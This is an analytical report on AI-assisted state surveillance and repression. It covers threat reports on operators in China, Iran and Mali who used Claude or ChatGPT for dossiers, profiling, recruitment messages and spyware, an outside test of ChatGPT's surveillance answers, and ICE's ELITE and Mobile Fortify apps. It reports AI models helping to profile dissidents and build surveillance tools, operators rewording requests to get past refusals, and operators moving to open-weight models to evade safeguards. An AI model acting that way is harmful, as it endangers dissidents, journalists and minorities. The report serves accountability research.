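Keyword software can find every post that names a protest, but it misses posts that only hint at one or that use a language it wasn't set up for. A language model handles both much better. An operator first collects posts with other software, then sends them to the model in batches with an instruction and a list of fields to fill in. The model returns a completed record for each writer, ready for a database.

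An account that Anthropic links to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean seller of intelligence tools, sent Claude about 25 social media posts at a time from users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. It asked for each writer's location, political leanings and group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for every finding. It also sorted people in the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government.

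Nobody has published a test of how often such labels are right, and a model's own confidence rating can't replace such a test. If active opponents are rare among the users, most people labelled as opponents could be wrongly labelled, as with the attack planners in the first section's example.

In another operation, which Anthropic attributes with medium confidence to a contractor for Chinese government clients, Claude processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. It scored each item for political sensitivity, replaced phrases such as "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities", and formatted the result as a restricted briefing. Some briefings recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out. "Politically sensitive" is a much vaguer criterion than the Xinjiang police app's rules, such as "uses WhatsApp", which an outsider can read and dispute. The operator may not know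 why one item scored higher than another.

In other cases the model wrote the software that collected or sorted data about the targets, work for which an agency would otherwise have hired engineers. The model never handled the data itself.

The operations below cover all these uses. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, but it gives a formal confidence level for only some of its attributions.

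| Operation | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Targets | Claude's task | Outcome beyond the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious affairs desk, China | A government-aligned intelligence operation ("we believe") | Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Presbyterian figures | Dossiers and daily digests | None reported |
| "Stability maintenance", China | A city cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau; no level given | Petitioners, rights defenders, critics abroad | Daily reports, a list of ten people, details of protest venues | None reported |
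| Uyghurs in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Uyghur fighters, people with access to them, Uyghur journalists abroad | Profiles and recruitment messages | Unknown whether anyone was recruited |
| Two Iranian units | Bodies tied to paramilitary and domestic security agencies (high confidence) | Iranians at home and opponents abroad | Analysis of posts, surveillance software | Some tools already in use |
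| S2T platform | The company or someone acting for it; no level given | Social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Sorting users, writing posts for fake accounts | Caught at the pilot stage |
| Mali's interception platform | A consultant for state intelligence ("likely") | Users of about 25 million SIM cards | Designing and writing the platform | Platform still deployed |

### Choosing targets at home

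The police academy student came closest to having Claude write an order against named people. Claude refused a request for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent, but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Under the guidance, officers would stop some of them from filing official complaints, summon some for coercive interviews, and closely monitor the movements and communications of others.

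Anthropic does not say whether the names came from material the student supplied, or what the ten people had done. Because a student wrote the list, it may never have reached an officer. The police unit in the same group of cases worked more routinely, using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to gather posts, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors.

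In Iran, an organisation with seven departments and offices across the provinces claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to run a social network analysis, which maps the connections between accounts, over 155,216 tweets. This produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts wrote the tweets, so we can't calculate what share was selected. Network analysis tends to favour well-connected people, so it can select an account for who replies to it as much as for what its owner writes.

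As in Xinjiang, whether the unit chose correctly depends on what it was looking for. All 39 may have been critics of the government, but nothing in the published account suggests that the unit checked whether any of them planned violence.

A second Iranian unit, based in the city of Qom, relied on Claude for its software engineering. One of its tools was a Firefox extension that posed as a guide to prayer times and collected users' identities from social networks. Others identified the users of a messaging service and matched phone numbers to names. These data linkage tools help police trace an anonymous account to a person with an address. Both units added data to a shared case system called Arman, where each file held a person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab labelled "action".

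The Malian case involved the most people by far. A single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, Bamako, built a platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. It monitored all three national mobile networks and collected call records, text messages and voice traffic. It could recognise a speaker who had changed SIM cards, infer secret meetings, match people against the national biometric register, and keep watchlists tied to particular places. Like the Xinjiang app, it also flagged people who used encryption or a VPN. Many people use these tools for ordinary privacy, so using them is weak evidence of crime.

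Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can obtain some of these records. One component of the platform used a language model to write a dossier on any phone number an officer entered. The consultant had the component's warrant requirement removed, so officers could get a dossier without showing any legal basis, and the system kept the data indefinitely. Mali's fight against armed insurgents gives its intelligence service a real reason to intercept calls, but it doesn't explain why judges should have no say in whose calls are intercepted. Anthropic cites reports by the US State Department and Human Rights Watch that Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, but it does not connect any of those cases to the platform.

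### Following critics abroad

Researchers use the term transnational repression for a government's efforts to silence people who have left the country. It used to require agents or informers abroad and people who could read the exiles' languages. Several of the Chinese operations used Claude to make up for a shortage of both.

The religious affairs desk compiled dossiers on people across Asia, from Catholic cardinals to private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Its templates had spaces for a target's activities related to China, scandals, and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", weaknesses that officials could exploit. The operator told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and to apply the state's label of "evil cult" to Falun Gong, so the operator had judged the group before any research on its members. The desk also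 gathered birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings.

The state security bureau asked for information about places as well as people, including the starting point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic calls this pre-operational intelligence but reports no operation that followed. The bureau also wrote a manual on using AI for such work, which suggests that it intended its staff to continue.

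The operation in Syria came closest to contacting its targets directly. Some Uyghurs there had joined units of the new Syrian army that China classes as terrorist groups. Any government would take an interest in armed groups it considers hostile, but the operator also planned to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad and flood platforms with complaints about them. It had extracted messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to turn them into Chinese-language profiles that identified people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause.

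The profiles also noted who still had relatives in Xinjiang, where the police had flagged people like Ms T for having a relative abroad. Only someone working with China's domestic security services could put pressure on those relatives in Xinjiang. Claude then drafted opening messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator did not speak, translated the replies as they arrived, and advised on the next message. The operator offered people money to report on the units.

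OpenAI's cases begin earlier and mostly involve planning and paperwork. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes accounts, probably in China, that wrote sales pitches for a tool to scan foreign social media for Chinese political topics, especially calls to attend human rights protests. According to the pitches, the tool's findings went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify this.

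OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of the movements of "high-risk" people, but the proposal never defined high risk. A system could go into use with specified data sources but no rule for choosing targets. OpenAI does not know whether anyone built the model.

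The most detailed of these accounts comes from a single user with ties to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) summarises the reports, which referred to more than 100 tactics and to 300 operators in one province. According to the reports, officers had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. Operators had also announced the death of the dissident Jie Lijian with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. VOA's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that such fakes were spreading online, which supports that part of the user's account.

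Much of this failed as propaganda. The user counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts drew more than 300 shares or comments. But shares and comments are a poor measure of harassment, because a threat needs to reach only one person. The reports also claimed that some dissidents had become less active or given up.

### Cheaper surveillance and the choice of targets

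In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not fundamentally changing whom governments target. The claim about cost and efficiency is well supported. One person in Mali did the work of an engineering team, and an operator without Arabic kept up a conversation in Syrian dialect for several days. They used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable and Mythos models.

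Anthropic says the religious affairs unit once had many teams of analysts, and that a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. This claim is harder to check. The detailed case study describes one operator running four streams of work at once, but it gives no headcount for the teams this office replaced. It is also unclear how much work went into each "investigation".

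Klein's second point holds for groups, since in nearly every case the operators went after communities their governments had long pursued, such as Tibetans, Falun Gong and Iranian opponents abroad. It is less convincing for individuals. An office with 1,000 hours of analysts' time a month that spends ten hours on each dossier can cover 100 people, and will presumably start with the most prominent. If a model cuts the time to one hour, the office can cover 1,000. The other 900 belong to the same communities as the first 100, but the office previously had no time for them.

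A college instructor and ten private citizens are the sort of people one would expect to find among the 900, but their cases don't prove that AI changed who gets targeted. Chinese police pursued obscure petitioners long before they had language models, and officials in Xinjiang detained thousands of ordinary people in a week using simple rules and a great deal of labour. Settling the question would require an agency's target lists from before and after it adopted AI, which no one outside the agencies has.

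The time each file takes also affects how careful an agency needs to be. When a file takes ten hours, a supervisor has a reason to ask whether the person is worth the effort. That question was always a weak safeguard, but it limited how many people the agency scrutinized. It matters much less when a file takes one hour.

### What a company's logs can establish

Companies choose which cases to include in their threat reports. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. It gives no total for surveillance accounts, so readers can't tell from the report how common this use is or whether it is growing. The report also leaves out operators who used another company's model or hid their purpose well enough to avoid detection.

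The gap is probably largest for the most capable agencies. Some people in OpenAI's cases used VPNs to reach a foreign service, an unusual way to handle secret work. OpenAI said in October 2025 that what it had seen, which it called a limited snapshot, fitted individual users rather than adoption by whole institutions. Anthropic later found a bureau with its own AI manual, which suggests more organised use, though only in that bureau.

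Threat reports also leave out governments that use a model with the company's permission, because these reports cover people who break the rules. What an approved customer may do depends on its contract. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* describes the company's attempt to exclude mass domestic surveillance of Americans from the uses its Pentagon contract allows.

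Another weakness is that much of the evidence consists of users' own claims, and people tend to exaggerate in sales pitches and in status reports to a boss. OpenAI therefore looked for outside evidence. After ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, the same user returned with a status report on what was clearly that campaign. OpenAI found the campaign's rare hashtag on several platforms from late October 2025, which fit the timing implied in the report. In the S2T case, what Anthropic saw closely matched a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. The attribution of the Syrian operation has no such outside support, so Anthropic's low confidence in it seems right.

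Outside experts have so far offered more analysis than confirmation. Three researchers from Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital spying, discussed Anthropic's report in October 2026, but every case they covered came from that report, according to anoni.net's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026).

The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI introduced its October 2025 cases with an argument for "democratic AI" that it had also made to the US government, and examples of Chinese misuse help it make that argument. But some of what the companies published is embarrassing to them. Anthropic disclosed that its model complied with one Chinese operation across many sessions without any intervention, which it had little reason to invent.

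### Refusals and an outside test

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits surveillance and profiling of people without their consent, including scoring activists and journalists or compiling dossiers on them. The company enforces the policy by training its models to refuse such requests and by finding and banning accounts that break it.

Claude was inconsistent in what it refused. It declined to help the operator in Syria with covert interrogation and with creating large numbers of fake personas, but helped with the recruitment messages. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but not many of their requests for surveillance software. Another Iranian operator was building spyware to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of that operator's openly malicious requests, but the operator still ended up with working tools.

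Requests for software are particularly hard to judge, because a web page for managing files on dissidents looks much the same to a programmer as one for managing patient files. A model that refused every such request would be useless for ordinary work. Sometimes a model gives only part of what a user wants. In a case from OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), a user with probable links to China asked for a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it.

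These examples come from the companies themselves. Hussain and Vincent (2026) ran an outside test for *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, sending 110 requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, each in a new session without logging in. Half of the requests were in plain language and half used wording designed to get past refusals. Hussain and Vincent drew the categories of request from earlier research on the risks of language models and from reports of real surveillance systems. One person read every response and judged whether it gave substantive help.

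| Category | Requests | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Planning cameras, checkpoints and sensors | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Writing surveillance code | 17 | 11 (65%) |
| Inferring private traits, such as health or immigration status | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 8 (44%) |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 15 | 8 (53%) |
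| Systems combining several of these | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| **All** | **110** | **73 (66%)** |

ChatGPT answered 33 of the 55 plain requests, or 60%, so users often needed no special wording. Its answer rate was highest for requests about combined systems, though these might be expected to raise the most concern. Hussain and Vincent take this to mean that the model does not account for the added risk of joining parts that look harmless separately. That is plausible, but the category had only 12 requests, so the result could also reflect how they were phrased.

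The percentages describe this set of requests and do not estimate how often ChatGPT helps real users with surveillance. Hussain and Vincent adjusted the requests during the test, and some of them, such as a plan for city cameras, have lawful uses. OpenAI's website did not show which version of the model was answering, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. A single reader labelled the answers, and two other AI models used as a check agreed with the labels between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time. That supports the labelling but does not show how useful the answers were. Hussain and Vincent did not compare them with what a person could find through an ordinary web search, and they counted a vague but substantive answer the same as a dangerous one.

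### Bans and models that run elsewhere

A ban works best when the company acts early. Anthropic found the S2T account during a pilot and saw no evidence that the later stages, which might have included hacking people's phones, had reached real targets. In Mali, the platform was already running on the intelligence service's own premises with a model installed there, so banning the consultant's account stopped only further design work.

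Some language models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot see what these users do with the model or cut them off. Klein told Axios that some operators had moved to such models once Anthropic's safeguards created too much friction. The "Peer Review" tool did not depend on OpenAI. Its code mostly named a small model from Meta, the owner of Facebook, for the analysis. The user behind the "cyber special operations" reports claimed that teams in one province had tried the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, although OpenAI could not confirm it.

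A ban still raises an operator's expenses, because an agency that has to run its own model needs engineers to install and maintain it. The consultant in Mali had avoided that expense by using Claude. But after a ban, the company can no longer see the operation, and a locally run model leaves no record with any outsider.

*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* reports that the Citizen Lab researchers urged AI companies to improve detection and refusal, preserve evidence, disclose cases, and notify people. Logs may be the only proof that an agency singled someone out, and a company could destroy that proof by deleting a banned account's data. Anthropic describes sharing identifiers and intelligence with industry partners and authorities, but does not mention notifying the ten Chinese citizens or the owners of the 39 Iranian accounts.

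It would be easiest to notify people who live abroad, who could warn relatives, change their phones or go to the local police. A warning could itself endanger someone inside China. In Xinjiang, a few calls from a foreign number were enough to put a woman in a camp, and a message from an American company about state surveillance might look more suspicious.

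## The apps US immigration officers use to choose whom to stop

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) finds, detains and deports people who have no legal right to stay in the United States. Its deportation officers use one phone app that shows possible targets as pins on a map and another that tries to identify people by their faces. As in Xinjiang, leaked documents describe part of how the software works. But in Oregon, a judge also ordered officers to testify in court about how they had chosen the people they stopped.

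### From government records to pins on a map

The map app, ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), comes from Palantir, an American company whose software combines records from many sources and makes them searchable. Much of what outsiders know about the app comes from *‘ELITE’*, a January 2026 article by the technology news site 404 Media that describes a leaked user guide and an ICE officer's testimony.

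ELITE starts by linking data. The guide names three sources of addresses: the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs public health programmes; US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles applications for visas and citizenship; and "CLEAR", probably the commercial database that Thomson Reuters sells under that name. Language models add addresses from criminal records and warrants, which are often hard for other software to read. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the public AI inventory of ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), lists no other use of AI. ICE also pays private investigators and bounty hunters to check where people live.

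An officer opens a map and filters it by identity details, location, criminal record or operation. The officer can pick people one at a time, or draw a shape around a few streets to select everyone whose pin falls inside it. The officer can also look up as many as 50 people at once by name, date of birth or Alien Number, the number the government gives each immigrant.

Selecting a pin opens a dossier with the person's name, photograph, Alien Number, date of birth and full address. It also shows which agency supplied the address and gives an "address confidence score". The officer adds people to a list, a supervisor approves it, and a team goes out to make the arrests.

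Sometimes leaders choose the targets. ELITE's "Special Operations" filter shows what the guide describes as "groups of pre-defined aliens specifically targeted by Leadership for action". Officers have to ask their superiors when to use it. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which catalogues changes in US immigration policy, the guide also indicates that officers may need to turn off ELITE's normal safeguards during these operations. In its January article, 404 Media pointed to the large operation then under way in Minneapolis, which focused partly on the city's Somali community, most of whom are US citizens. The filter would let leaders define a group once and have it appear on every officer's map, though the Minneapolis operation doesn't establish that ELITE had a filter for Somalis.

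ELITE is part of a larger set of Palantir systems. The company has run ICE's case management software since 2014, mainly for criminal investigations. In April 2025 ICE gave it a further $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system to help select and arrest people for deportation, track in near real time who leaves the country voluntarily, and organise the logistics of removal. The whole contract could be worth nearly $160 million. *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, describes ELITE as the layer that turns those back-office records into something a team can use in the street.

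### What the confidence score rates

The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on where the address came from and how recent it is, so a new address from a reliable agency would presumably score higher than an old one from a less reliable source. The guide's examples include addresses rated 98.95 and 77.25.

The score does not measure whether the person may be deported. A naturalised citizen who filed a change of address last month could have a score of 99, while someone under a deportation order who has moved three times might score 20. Unless ICE checks the scores against what officers find at the door, a score such as 77.25 is only a ranking, not a true probability.

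An officer from ICE's Fugitive Operations Unit, identified in court records as JB, testified that the app gives a probability but that "there's no such thing as 100 percent". JB said officers go where the pins are dense. If a house has one pin and perhaps a 10% chance that the person lives there, "you're not going to go there".

Suppose ICE knows of a man with a deportation order whose address has a score of 95, and of an apartment complex with 40 pins whose scores average 60. If the scores are accurate, a team has a 95% chance of finding the man at his address and can expect to find 24 people at the complex. A team that needs several arrests a day will choose the complex, although each pin there is much less reliable.

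Suppose that 25 of the 40 people at the complex are naturalised citizens or have valid visas, and that the other 15 can be deported. If the same mix holds for the 24 who really live there, ICE may remove nine of them, so the precision of the pins is 38%. Even if ICE improved its data until every address deserved a score of 100, it would find all 40 people and precision would still be 38%. Only checking each person's legal status would raise it, and the guide does tell officers to "confirm removability prior to action".

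Biometric Update argues that the scores also suit the legal limits on entering homes. A database score of 80 for an address isn't enough for a judge to issue a search warrant, which requires specific evidence about a particular person and place. ICE mostly makes civil arrests on administrative warrants, which immigration officials issue instead of judges, and does so in public places such as pavements and car parks. A team waiting in a car park cares less about which flat someone lives in than about how many likely targets will walk past.

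### The Woodburn raid

On 30 October 2025 ICE officers waited in three unmarked SUVs outside an apartment complex in Woodburn, an Oregon town with many farm workers. The Portland field office had sent them there based on "intelligence", and JB's testimony suggested they had used ELITE to generate leads. One member of the team called the place "target rich" in a group text. JB said this meant officers had checked several number plates in the area and found vehicles whose owners had "either a criminal or immigration nexus".

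Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* covers the raid and the judge's later opinion. An "immigration nexus" could be any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, even by people who had immigrated lawfully and since become citizens. By that definition, almost every naturalised American has one, as does everyone who has ever renewed a green card, the permit for permanent residents. Testimony also described ELITE's leads as generally "not accurate".

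The officers read out number plates at random to a colleague, who ran them through a database. They saw a man get into a white van, checked its plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. Without confirming that the driver was the owner, they followed the van, broke the driver's window and pulled out a 45-year-old woman, known in court by her initials, M-J-M-A-. One of them photographed her face to identify her. ICE moved her the same day to a detention centre in Tacoma, in neighbouring Washington state. Her lawyers say the authorities arrested more than 30 other people in the same operation.

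| Tool | What it told the officers | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| ELITE | Many people with an immigration history probably lived in the area | Whether ICE could lawfully deport any of them |
| Number plate check | The van's owner was on a target list | Who was in the van |
| Face matching | A "similar person", then somebody else | Who the woman was |

The officers used each result to decide their next step, but none was evidence against M-J-M-A- herself. They later said they had suspected smuggling or trafficking, a claim the judge called unfounded and a pretext. He found that they had gone to Woodburn and similar towns because many farmworkers live there. In this report's terms, the officers used farm work as a proxy for immigration status, and the density shown on a map made it easy to apply that proxy to a whole building.

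The team was also under pressure to make arrests. An agent testified to verbal orders to aim for eight a day, and Stephen Miller, the president's homeland security adviser, has spoken publicly of a national target of 3,000 a day. In Xinjiang, quotas led officials to detain people at random. The officers in Oregon did check plates and faces, so the evidence there doesn't go that far, but a quota rewards a team for going where there are many people, and a map of pins shows where they are.

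### What the injunction covers

US immigration law lets officers arrest someone without a warrant only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officers can get one. M-J-M-A- and Victor Cruz Gamez, a 56-year-old grandfather who has lived in the United States since 1999, sued over the second condition. Cruz Gamez testified that ICE had held him for three weeks although he had a valid work permit and a pending visa application, Oregon Public Broadcasting reported in *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there’s a risk* (2026).

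Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ruled for them in an order on 4 February 2026 and explained his reasoning in an opinion on 27 February. He found that ICE in Oregon had a practice of arresting people without warrants and without considering whether each person was likely to flee. His preliminary injunction forbids such arrests across the state. ICE must also report every 30 days on any warrantless arrests and document the facts behind them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

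ICE can still use ELITE under the injunction, which sets no standard of accuracy for the app and does not address whether officers may choose a neighbourhood by the density of its pins. The judge warned that the data could be wrong and could lead agents to pursue people who were in the country lawfully, but he did so to show that the officers had lacked individual grounds for the arrests they made. US courts rarely let people challenge how an agency picked them for investigation, and the app came before a judge here only because an arrest followed.

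A good address score may even count against a warrantless arrest, because if ICE is confident that a person has a settled address, officers have more reason to think they can get a warrant and come back. ICE did have a tool for flight risk, the "Hurricane Score," which rated from one to five how likely people were to disappear while their cases were pending. It covered only people ICE was already processing. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department had retired it by July 2026.

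The government argued that a late January 2026 memo had solved the problem. In it, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told agents to make and record a finding about the likelihood of escape for every warrantless arrest. Kasubhai replied that the memo didn't match what he had heard in court. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit in April, and in June Kasubhai certified a class, so the case covers everyone in Oregon whom ICE arrests in this way.

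In September four immigrants testified that ICE had arrested them in 2026 without valid warrants. One officer, J.G., admitted that his report of an arrest in Medford falsely said he had known the man's immigration status before the stop. OPB's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026) describes the 2 November ruling, in which Judge Kasubhai found that J.G. had lied and that ICE had broken the injunction. The government had counted 13 warrantless arrests between February and August, but the judge found that there had been significantly more because many of ICE's warrants were invalid. The judge also noted nearly identical wording in reports of different arrests.

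He ordered the government to hand over all its arrest documents, along with body camera footage of arrests since 1 September. The order bears on a weakness in the Lyons memo's safeguard, because a written finding about each person protects people only if the officer makes it before the arrest and writes it truthfully. The government denies that it failed to comply.

### Addresses from Medicaid

ELITE is useful only if its addresses are current, and few agencies have more current ones than those that pay for medical care. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, is run jointly by the states and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency within HHS. Under a 2019 rule, ICE did not use health care data for immigration enforcement. The Trump administration dropped that rule, and in July 2025 CMS and ICE signed an agreement to share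 data.

A group of mostly Democratic-led states, eventually 22, sued to stop the sharing. In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco blocked it on the ground that the departments had abruptly abandoned their old policy without a reasoned explanation. The departments then published an explanation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), his second ruling, gave each side part of what it wanted.

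Judge Chhabria accepted that DHS had always had the authority to request basic Medicaid data, according to *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (2026). CMS could therefore share the citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people in the country unlawfully. All other data stayed off limits in the states that had sued, because Chhabria found the rest of the policy "totally unclear". The records of citizens and green card holders also stayed off limits in those states.

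That line is hard to apply to a health insurance file. Immigrants without legal status can't enrol in ordinary Medicaid, and the emergency care Medicaid does cover for them makes up less than 1% of its spending. ICE therefore has no legitimate reason to look for most people in the files, and a crude filter will let it see many of their records. Even a correct record about an undocumented man gives ICE the address of the wife and children he lives with, who may be citizens.

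The order took effect on 6 January 2026. The next day CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. Another dataset, of refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. The states suspected a breach by March and asked the court to enforce its order. At a hearing on 30 April the government agreed to stop using the data for the time being, and Chhabria warned that if it could not be "sufficiently careful then it can't use the information". He formally paused the sharing in late May, after officials admitted what they had sent.

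In July, Joffe-Block (2026) reported for NPR, in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the same file again while sharing data from states outside the lawsuit. Alberto Briseno, an ICE section chief, declared that staff had deleted the second copy and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the January file. Briseno said technical difficulties made it hard to promise that ICE had found every version.

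ICE had also passed the January file to Palantir. When the states asked how the government had made sure its contractors deleted the data, officials answered that ICE had shared it in a Microsoft Teams chat and that the data had since been deleted from the chat. Another document appears to show ICE staff asking Palantir to delete the file. Neither step would remove a copy that someone had saved elsewhere. The filings show that Palantir received the records, but they don't show whether any became pins in ELITE.

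Meanwhile the government asked Chhabria to let ICE have data on a much broader group, potentially every immigrant without some form of permanent status. The states answered that an agency that could not find the Medicaid records it already held was not entitled to more. On 3 September 2026 he ruled that ICE may not have the data of immigrants with valid visas, according to the Becker's article *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was sceptical about two other groups: people who came to the country as children and are protected under the DACA programme, and people with temporary protected status, which covers nationals of certain countries in crisis. He told the two sides to agree on the limits.

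The dispute matters for accuracy as well as privacy. If patients believe that a clinic's records lead to raids, some will stay away or give a false address. The addresses would then become less reliable for ICE too, but the confidence score would not reflect this because it depends on the source and date of a record.

### Recruits and a missing privacy assessment

US agencies normally publish a privacy assessment before they use a system like ELITE. The assessment sets out what personal data the system holds, who may see it and how it is protected. DHS never published one for ELITE, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, told Loftus that the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse.

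The gap matters more because ICE hired over 12,000 people in a rushed recruitment drive, and thousands started work before their background checks were complete. Five ICE officials in different regions said that ELITE comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone. One officer who joined in the drive said that recruits could open it without full clearance and that some of them "should've never been hired". All five officials said that officers without completed checks were still working in their areas, some nearly a year after joining.

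The five accounts are anonymous but agree with one another, and neither DHS nor Palantir answered The Intercept's questions. The danger goes beyond bad arrests, because an app that gives a person's photograph and home address would also be useful to a stalker or a violent former partner.

Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE and DHS for records on ELITE and ImmigrationOS, including training material and Palantir's contracts. A privacy assessment would have made some of this public without a lawsuit.

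### Mobile Fortify and the "definitive" match

The second app, Mobile Fortify, helps officers identify people whose names they don't know. ICE began using it in May 2025. An officer points the phone's camera at someone's face, and the app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs the matching software. If no face matches, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints, which the system compares with those in IDENT, the government's largest store of biometric records. The app returns possible matches with their names and immigration details.

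The app searches collections of more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Searching more images creates more chances for a false match. If the software mistook one person's photo for another's only once in a billion comparisons, a search through all 1.2 billion images would still return about one wrong face on average, in addition to any right one. If a person's picture is not in the collections, any name the app returns is wrong.

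According to an internal privacy document, which 404 Media obtained through a records request and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises, people cannot decline a scan and officers may scan anyone "regardless of citizenship or immigration status". The government keeps the pictures and fingerprints for 15 years, even when a scan finds no match, so those of a citizen scanned by mistake in 2025 will stay on file until 2040. Agents have also scanned protesters, whose records the next section covers.

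ICE told members of Congress that a match in its facial recognition app is a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. That preference has some basis, because a birth certificate has no photograph and a person could carry somebody else's.

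But the app may identify the wrong person, or identify the right person but return an outdated record, for instance one from before they became a citizen. The DHS inventory also describes the output more modestly, as "possible matches". Treating a match as definitive defeats the main purpose of human review, which is to let an officer weigh evidence that contradicts the match.

The same 404 Media article reports a CBP official's testimony that the app gave two different names, both wrong, for a woman agents had detained in an Oregon raid. If ICE had applied its own rule, it would have accepted both names as her identity. The details fit the case of M-J-M-A-, in which the first search produced a "similar person" and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". The judge noted in the opinion that only fingerprinting could have established who she was.

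The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory entry, *Mobile Fortify*, gives no error rate for the app in the field and states that ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models. WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used the app 100,000 times. At that volume, a 1% error rate would mean 1,000 wrong results, and a 0.1% rate would mean 100. Nine Democratic senators who asked ICE to stop using the app warned that errors fall more heavily on people of colour. British police tests have produced figures on that question.

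It is also unclear which rule officers must follow. The *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC and its allies, quotes the last DHS policy they knew of, which said a face match could not be the "sole basis" for enforcement. WIRED reported that the department approved the app after removing its department-wide limits on face recognition. The app's results have come before a judge in the M-J-M-A- case, but the injunction does not stop officers from using the app.

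A simpler version is meant for local police who help with immigration work. After a scan, it displays an instruction either to contact ICE so the agency can detain the person, or to let the person go. More than 1,000 state and local agencies could eventually get such a tool. An officer who sees only that instruction, without the candidate's photo or record, cannot review the match.

### Promises of human review

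The government's general defence is that software only supplies leads and officers decide. According to the inventory entry for ELITE, officers "review and validate" the output, and enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. There is a reasonable case for using the tool this way, since officers have always had to find people from old court papers, and better addresses should mean fewer raids on the wrong home. Palantir says its work for ICE is intended to promote efficiency, transparency and accountability.

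The promise affects which rules apply. Under White House rules, an AI tool is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Law enforcement tools start with that label, but an agency can remove it. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that in January 2026 DHS removed the label from 46 of its active tools, including ELITE. Tools without the label are exempt from mandatory testing, impact assessments and appeals.

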